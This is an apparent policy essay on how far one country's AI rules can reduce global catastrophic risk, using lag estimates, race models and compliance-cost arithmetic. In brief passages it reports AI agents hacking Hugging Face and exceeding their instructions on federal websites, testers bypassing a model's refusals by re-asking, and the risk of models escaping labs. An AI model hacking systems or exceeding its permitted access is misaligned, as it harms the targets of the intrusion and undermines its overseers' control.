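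The earlier promise was not absolute either, because version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax because of competitors, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it made this change.

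Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, thinks the old promise was a mistake even on safety grounds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a damaging pause. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both held back. He believes some companies close behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, a promise to stop when everyone else stops may never take effect, because some competitors don't want a mutual pause.

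Critics object less to the reasoning than to how Anthropic had presented the policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, which made future coordination among laboratories and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for breaking its promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another critic complained that few people had mentioned the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make.

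The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warns of a cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which leads companies to weaken their commitments further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Competition is a plausible cause, but it doesn't excuse everything the companies do. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, points out that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts, while its leaders warn about the dangers of racing.

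Companies can pause briefly on their own, as OpenAI did with some of its training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, but competition makes a long or open-ended pause hard to sustain. In June Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front but accomplish much less.

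This history is a strong argument against relying on voluntary promises, but a weaker one against domestic law. A Californian or federal statute could make Anthropic and OpenAI meet the same standard at the same time, so neither would lose ground to the other by complying. It could also spare them from negotiating a slowdown with each other, which might break competition law. Williams and Freund similarly argue that Anthropic's own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation. But domestic law alone can't solve the problem of competitors in other countries.

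### Two ways to calculate the risk

How much that remaining problem matters depends on how the risks from different projects combine. Suppose, for illustration, that two projects, one at home and one abroad, each have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe.

If either project can cause a disaster independently of the other, the world is safe only if both avoid it. For any number of projects, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is one project's risk. If a domestic and a foreign project each carry a 10% risk, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A domestic rule that halved the risk at home would reduce the total to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%. Removing the domestic risk would still leave the foreign project's 10%, which no domestic rule of this kind could reduce.

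Now suppose the first project to reach some decisive level of capability settles the outcome, because it either causes a catastrophe or succeeds safely and can prevent later projects from causing one. Suppose also that the domestic project has a 90% chance of being first. If the risk is 10% whichever project is first, the total risk is 10%. Halving the domestic project's risk reduces the total to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 5.5%.

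| Risk from the home project | Total if either project can cause disaster | Total if the first project settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 0% | 10% | 1% |

The same domestic rule cuts the total by about a quarter in one case and by nearly half in the other. People who agree on a law's domestic effects can therefore disagree about how much it matters. Someone who expects many dangerous projects will focus on the 10% that remains, while someone who expects the leader to decide the outcome will care most about making the leader careful.

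The effect of domestic rules also depends on how many of the projects are at home. With one project at home and four abroad, each with an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 41%, and removing the domestic risk lowers it only to about 34%. With three projects at home and one abroad, the total would be about 34%, and removing the domestic risk would lower it to 10%. A law that covers several competing companies can therefore reduce the total risk far more than a promise by one of them.

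Independence is also a strong assumption. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw that makes one system uncontrollable might affect the others. In the extreme case, both projects fail in the same circumstances and the total risk is 10%. Making only the home project safe would then not reduce the total risk, because the foreign project would still fail whenever the home project would have. But if the home developer found a remedy and the foreign one adopted it, the total would fall to zero. The spread of safety research therefore matters more when the projects share more weaknesses.

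Neither calculation fits every route to catastrophe. Misuse is closer to separate risks, because each poorly protected model gives attackers another chance, although a second model adds less risk if the same attackers could already use the first. Loss of control could follow either pattern. The first project would settle the outcome only if its developer could stop or withstand later ones, and finishing first would not by itself provide that ability. The MIRI team's prediction that the second-placed country would catch up and continue implies that a lead alone would not settle the outcome. War fits neither calculation well, because the danger comes from how governments react to each other's projects.

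### Insufficient is not the same as useless

The argument refutes the claim that domestic rules alone can reliably prevent a global catastrophe. Its premises are plausible for loss of control and misuse, especially if advanced AI arrives soon. Its conclusion holds even in the more favourable calculation, where 1% of the risk remains after the home project becomes perfectly safe. Transparency and reporting rules would leave more risk, since they don't make any project perfectly safe.

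The argument would need a further premise to show that domestic rules are useless, for example that the regulated projects add no danger, which is hard to believe of the companies at the frontier. Showing that the rules are harmful would require evidence that they increase the danger from other projects, perhaps by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Both calculations assume that regulation changes neither the foreign project's risk nor its chance of building advanced AI first.

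Advocates of a treaty also cannot dismiss domestic rules merely because those rules leave some risk. The MIRI team accepts that a pause without global coverage "cannot fully eliminate the risk" of catastrophe either. It argues that its proposed agreement would reduce the risk by slowing dangerous projects outside the coalition and making them easier to detect.

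## How much of frontier AI one country's rules can cover

A country's rules can remove most of the danger only if most of the dangerous AI projects are in that country. Defenders of domestic rules argue that the United States meets this condition, because three American companies build the most capable models and most AI chips are in the United States. They conclude that American law could cover most dangerous development without any other government's consent.

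American rules could cover a little over 70% of frontier AI measured by computing power, or 100% measured by who makes the very best models. Both figures overstate how much domestic rules protect, because developers outside American law reach the same level some months later.

### Computing power

A country's share of computing power is the number of operations per second its AI chips can perform, divided by the world total. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters (large groups of chips used to train AI) and China had 15%. The estimate includes only clusters that Epoch could identify. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

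A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, tracks chips using customs records and domestic production data. It puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates use methods that differ too much for the change in China's share from 15% to 10% to count as a trend.

Smuggling could account for a difference of that size. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the customs records missed all of these chips, China's share would be closer to 15%. The smuggling estimate leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch says US rules generally allowed such renting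 at the time.

A country can regulate data centres that its companies own abroad as well as those on its own soil. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An American law that made these five companies check what their customers were training would cover some Chinese projects that rent their data centres in third countries.

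China is unlikely to catch up in hardware soon. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

A small share of the world's chips can be enough to build a dangerous model. Kimi K3's main training run probably took about 10^25 operations, which ten thousand advanced chips could perform in under two weeks. China has many times that number, so having only 10% of the world's chips doesn't prevent its companies from training models near the frontier. The small share would be a bigger obstacle if dangerous systems needed much larger training runs or were dangerous only when millions of copies ran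 at once.

### The leading developers

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Epoch notes that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States. The US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also held all top ten places in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis on 8 December 2026, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The highest-ranked Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth.

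One country's rules cover a much smaller share of the relevant developers if less advanced models are dangerous too. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Rules for those three companies might cover the whole danger for a while if only the world's most advanced model could escape human control. But if a model from a year ago could already help a criminal attack a hospital's network, the rules would miss most of the relevant developers.

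### Months of lag

The lag is how long developers the law doesn't cover take to reach the level of those it does. It is the time between the release of a follower's new model and the release of the earliest American model with about the same score. For example, GLM-5.1, from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 149.9 on Epoch's index when it came out on 7 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind.

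The result is imprecise. Epoch's error range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, and a score at the top of that range would put it close to GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released only a month earlier. The average gap is more reliable. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch AI has also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind closed models on average, and eight points lower on the index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by eight points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so the same gap in points doesn't always correspond to the same gap in months.

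CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the benchmarks in advance. Two used tasks that aren't public, so developers were unlikely to have trained on them.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This keeps a model from earning a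 high rating just by doing well on easy tasks.

On the resulting scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro rated 800 and GPT-5.5 rated 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times as good. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber skills.

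Britain's AI Security Institute tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 only got as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months the institute measured for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. It may be slightly narrower still, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

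UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared Kimi K3 with other models in a joint test published in July and updated in August, but did not estimate its lag in months. Besides the simulated attack in which K3 averaged 17 steps out of 32, they asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2, while the leading American models averaged 76%. They report that K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results compare the models' underlying skill, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

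| Measure | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average; 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and cyber | About 6 months; about 4 in cyber |
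| UK AISI, summer 2026 | Two open-weight models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber only | None given; far below the best US models |

### Why the measures disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind by its developer's results, five months behind on the British institute's short tasks and eight months behind in CAISI's tests. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, both too close to the maximum for a large gap to appear. On a test of abstract reasoning that DeepSeek hadn't reported, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

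Developers have an incentive to choose tests that suit them. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, by scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 for popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability (*Import AI 465*). Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but results on private tests also suggest this.

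The gap between the best American and Chinese models looks smallest on public leaderboards. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at only 2.7%. Leaderboards such as Arena show people two anonymous answers, ask which is better, and turn the votes into chess-style ratings. The percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink it without changing how often each model wins. If the leader had about 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and people would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. That is a small difference, but many of their questions are easy enough for both models, so the votes are weak evidence of whether either model could hack a bank.

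Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up with the US, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap between the two countries on the benchmark LiveBench was 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% by October.

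Then the gap appeared to widen. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model was four points behind the leader in January and 18 points behind on 8 December. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to questions that aren't public and 55% to complex tasks for AI agents. New models also contributed. Huxiu reports that in little more than a month the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

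Four to eight months therefore seems the best estimate of the lag for 2026, with eight more likely on difficult and unfamiliar tasks. The private tests deserve more weight than the leaderboards because catastrophic misuse and loss of control would both depend on a model doing hard tasks that its developer hadn't prepared it for.

### What a lag is worth

Suppose an American company builds the first model that could cause a global catastrophe on 1 January 2028. Suppose also that American law prevents every American model from causing one but has no effect abroad. The most advanced foreign developer reaches the same level L months later. From then on, assume a 1% risk each month that its models cause a catastrophe. The 1% is invented, to illustrate how much the lag matters. Over the three years to the end of 2030, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^(36 − L).

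| Lag | Foreign developer reaches the dangerous level | Share of the three years with full coverage | Risk of catastrophe by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 January 2028 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 months | 1 May 2028 | 11% | 28% |
| 8 months | 1 September 2028 | 22% | 25% |
| 14 months | 1 March 2029 | 39% | 20% |

American law covers every dangerous developer on the first day, but only temporarily. Even the longest lag behind the frontier that Epoch has recorded leaves two-thirds of the risk in place. A country with 100% coverage today has some months before that coverage declines, and how much they help depends on how people use them.

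The British institute calls the lag "preparation time". If defenders use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses in important software before an open-weight model can exploit them, the monthly risk after that model arrives might be far below 1%. If repairs cut it to 0.2%, an eight-month lag would leave a total risk of about 5% instead of 25%. In this example the repairs reduce the risk far more than the delay itself does, but defenders need the delay to make them.

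Eight months is less time than California needed for SB 53, which took effect almost twelve months after it was introduced. Only the longest of the three lags in the table would have been long enough to pass a similar law from scratch.

The example also assumes that American companies keep going at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the relevant gap for a slowdown is the one that would exist if the leader slowed. A follower that builds its own technology would close the gap, but one that mostly copies the leader might slow down too.

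### Open weights

The last column of the table treats the foreign developer as a single project. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many more people could misuse it, and many of them may live in the country with the strict law. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model. Clark argues that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies that a government can supervise, and that releases like this one undermine that assumption.

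DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards did little to slow the British testers. It sometimes refused a cyber task, but they got past this by asking again a few times. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro was less capable, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

For misuse, then, the relevant lag is between the best closed model and the best open-weight one, which Epoch puts at about four months. This lag matters only if open-weight models reach a dangerous level. K3 did not gain full control of a target in any of the 41 tests, which suggests that in July open-weight models were still some way from the most dangerous cyber skills. The British institute declined to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the sudden jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made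 in April.

American companies also publish model weights. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. A US law could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, though it couldn't stop Moonshot.

### How much followers owe to the leader

Coverage would last longer if followers couldn't advance without the leader's help. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the abilities of Chinese models into a part that comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part comes through smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return home, and the use of American models to do research. They give distillation particular attention because they think it may matter a lot and would be comparatively easy to reduce.

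Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls restrict. The Decoder explains how K3's uneven results could fit the distillation accusation. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced cyberattacks, so a company that collected Claude's answers as training data would get plenty of ordinary programming but very few working exploits. A model trained on those answers would do well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits, as K3 did.

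This pattern suggests distillation, but Moonshot could also have produced it by concentrating on ordinary programming, which customers pay for. CAISI found the opposite pattern in Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in cyber skills than overall. Either Z.ai relied less on distillation, or distillation doesn't reliably leave a model further behind in cyber skills than overall.

There is better evidence that distillation is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American output. It is harder to say how much this helps. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects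 that distillation is a widely accepted technique in the industry, which American companies have begun to describe as theft and a threat to national security. That is a reasonable complaint about the label, but it doesn't affect how much one country's rules can cover, because distillation shortens the lag whether or not it is legal.

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against distillation, and Washington had restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. Together these measures delayed major Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expected its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown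 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delays show that the leading country can influence the lag, though not how much distillation contributed, because both measures took effect around the same time.

Theft could erase the lag altogether, because a follower might steal a model's weights before the American developer had even released it.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these lags compare release dates, but a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. The lag in what developers can build is the lag between releases, plus the time the leader holds back its model, minus the time the follower holds back its own. If an American company waited three months to release its model and a Chinese company waited one, a six-month lag between releases would mean the Chinese company built its model eight months later.

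American companies probably hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do. Anthropic gave only limited access to Mythos in April, while Moonshot has published its best work quickly. If so, the true American lead is longer than the public one. But this estimate is unreliable, because a Chinese company or military laboratory might also have a strong unreleased model that doesn't appear in any benchmark.

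Unreleased models matter most for loss of control, since a system could escape from the laboratory before any customer had used it. American rules can do more to prevent this than release dates suggest, because they can reach a large share of frontier AI, provided that they cover companies' internal use of their models.

### Faster progress with the same lag

If AI progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. CAISI's figures imply that the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months. If progress were twice as fast and DeepSeek stayed eight months behind, the gap would be about 920 points, and the American model's odds of solving a given task would be about 200 times DeepSeek's, instead of 14 times.

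AI systems may have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26%. If AI does speed up this research, the company with the best system gains the most at first. A follower would get similar help when it built a comparable system, but it would have fewer chips to run it on, so its lag in months might also grow. The follower could instead pay for access to the American models and use them to speed up its own research.

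A widening capability gap would help the leader in some ways. If American defenders had a model with 200 times the odds of success on a given task, they might find software weaknesses that an attacker using the older model would miss. The gap would also make it more likely that the first company to build a very powerful system determined the outcome, good or bad, before anyone else built one. But it wouldn't stop a follower from reaching a given level of dangerous capability eight months after the leader, however far ahead the leader was by then.

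## What domestic rules do to a leading country's lead

Defenders can use the months before foreign developers catch up to repair software, and the leading companies could use them to slow down and test a dangerous system. Many opponents of regulation think domestic rules waste this time. If they are right, a law could make the companies it covers more careful and still make catastrophe more likely.

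The argument that domestic rules shrink a country's lead is strong against a long halt by one country, but weak against transparency and reporting rules, because those probably shorten the United States' lead by only a few days. Decisions about selling chips to China can change the lead by months.

### Why a smaller lead might be dangerous

American officials mostly talk about beating China in AI. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to do this was to out-innovate China, not to burden developers with European-style rules. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

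Carl Shulman, a researcher who worries more about catastrophe than about the US falling behind, reaches a similar conclusion about unilateral pauses. The online essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI* argued against building human-level AI at all. In a May 2025 comment on it, Shulman replied that the closer the international race is when AI becomes very powerful, the less room anyone has to work on alignment, which means making systems do what people intend. He argued that an early American pause would use up the lead before it was most needed. He compared such a pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

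Shulman supports some regulation. He thinks the American and Chinese governments should be able to stop their own companies from negligently building AI that overthrows the government, and he supports agreements between the two countries to use that power together. A law that created the power but reserved it for later use would fit his argument.

Another commenter, Larks, described three ways in which a pause by one country might not make the race closer. The other country might gain such a large lead that it had more slack than anyone had before. It might feel less rushed and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two unlikely and saw some truth in the third, but he still expected the gap to close. He also expected most of the slowing to come early, when it would matter less.

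In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued more broadly against a pause. She said that researchers learn to align AI by testing their ideas on current models and correcting what goes wrong, so a pause would leave them studying old ones. She also argued that chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI could leap forward when it ended, and that some researchers would move to countries with looser rules or continue illegally.

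The second point depends on how long the pause lasts. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar buys 16 times as much after ten years but only about 15% more after six months. The third point is plausible for a ban on training, but few people would emigrate because of a requirement to report incidents.

### A model of the race

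*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to examine the worry about tight races. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

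A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team doesn't mind which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

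For example, with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If something halves the lead, safety falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%, which illustrates Shulman's argument about slack.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider regulation, but their model can easily include a law that sets a minimum level of safety for the leader alone. In the table, the lead stays at 0.4 and the enmity at 0.8, and the leader does no more than the law requires.

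| Minimum safety for the leader | Who finishes first | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 0.5 | Leader | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | Runner-up | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.9 | Runner-up | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | Runner-up | 0.6 | 40% |

A law does the most damage when it requires slightly more precaution than the leader can take and still stay ahead, because the runner-up then overtakes by cutting nearly all of its own precautions. A very strict law lowers the risk of disaster, since the runner-up can then win while keeping more of its precautions. An American official might still hate that result, because China would have won. So officials who mainly fear losing may favor different policies from those who mainly fear catastrophe.

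The model is heavily simplified. In it, precautions always slow a team down, though in practice a company that finds a fault early may save time. The race also ends when one team finishes, as in the earlier calculation in which the first project settles the outcome. If later projects remain dangerous, finishing first does less to prevent a catastrophe.

The model also depends on enmity (e), which is hard to measure. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) objected in the comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI* that AI developers don't face the usual race, because extinction would kill the winner too, and higher incomes and better medicine would spread well beyond the company that built the AI. He thinks developers race because they disagree about the risk. In the model's terms, he is claiming that e is close to 0, which would let the leader choose complete safety with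 hardly any lead. That may be roughly true of some engineers, but it doesn't seem true of Trump or Cruz.

In the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 0.9, the risk of disaster is 55% if nobody knows them and 70% if everybody does. A law that publicised capabilities could therefore make the race more dangerous. But companies already advertise their benchmark scores, so a rival would probably learn little about who is ahead from a published safety plan.

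### What compliance costs in days

The harm a domestic rule does by slowing the leading country depends on how much of the lead it uses up. Scott Alexander made a rough estimate of this in a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. The main expense he identified was testing whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon.

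He estimated the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that did such tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training GPT-6 might cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1% of the training cost. He added another 1% for measures that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

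Alexander also estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. A rule that raises costs by 2% would reduce the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. To convert that into time, suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power is worth the same time T, and that a company with a fixed budget pays for compliance by training a smaller model. A cost increase of c then shortens the lead by T × log₁₀(1 + c). For 2%, log₁₀(1.02) is about 0.0086, so the rule shortens the lead by less than 1%.

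| Increase in training cost | Share of a tenfold lead | Time lost if the lead is worth 1 year | Time lost if it is worth 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.6 days | 3 days |
| 2% | 0.9% | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 4% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 30% | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

In the race model, a 2% cost would raise the risk of disaster from 50% to about 50.4%. A reporting rule would more than offset that increase if it reduced the risk by half a percentage point in some other way, perhaps by alerting the government to a fault that several companies shared.

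One to two years seems too high an estimate for T, the lead a country gets from having ten times the computing power. The United States has roughly five to seven times China's computing power, which by Alexander's conversion should mean a lead of 8 to 20 months, but the measured lead has averaged seven months. If T is shorter, domestic rules take even fewer days off the lead, but the same share of it.

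Rules would use up more of the lead under other assumptions. If the American advantage in computing power were only twofold, a rule that raised costs by 2% would use up about 3% of it. Alexander also concedes that his estimate could be ten times too low and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each raised costs by 10% would multiply the total by 2.6 and use up about 41% of a tenfold lead, or five to ten months, which could easily decide a close race.

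The calculation doesn't work for rules that make a company wait. If a law required 30 days of government testing before the next training run could begin, the company would lose 30 days however much money it had. The California, New York and Illinois laws don't require approval before training or release. The Senate's draft bill could let the government block a release, so the delay would depend on how fast officials decided and whether the company could keep developing the model in the meantime.

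Rules about safe development could also slow companies more than rules about disclosure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its system for monitoring AI agents during training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it). If monitored inference made up half of a company's computing, monitoring would raise its total computing needs by 10%, which is two to four weeks in the table. OpenAI chose to do this monitoring, but a law might one day require it of every company.

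Alexander thinks rules on how people use AI are a bigger threat to American competitiveness. His example is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which he says would require schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether their AI discriminates. Such rules affect many small organisations that can't spread the cost over a $25 billion training run, and China hopes to win by applying AI widely. But these rules have little to do with which country first trains a dangerous model.

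### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, which gives a rough idea of how far a mandatory delay would set a developer back. On 18 August it revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its training environments and monitor more of its models' activity.

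The second pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon reported it on 26 September, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites.

The two pauses add up to 25 days, at least four times the delay from a 2% compliance burden. They equal between a tenth and a fifth of a lag of four to eight months. OpenAI may have lost less time than that, because other kinds of work continued during the first pause, or more, because its biggest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when that pause ended. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

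The country's lead probably suffered much less than OpenAI's position did. Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When one American company pauses and another doesn't, the best American model keeps improving. By December the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one index had widened, though restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips may explain some of that. A law that stopped every American company for 25 days would have tested the lead more severely.

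In September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Delaying a release costs a company sales, but it could preserve or even lengthen the country's lead if research continues and rivals have less to copy.

These events partly support Belrose's argument about learning from current models. OpenAI built and ran very capable agents, and so discovered how they misbehaved. But it kept running smaller training experiments while the largest run was on hold, and moved safety research into the new secure environments first. A halt on larger models doesn't have to stop researchers from studying existing ones.

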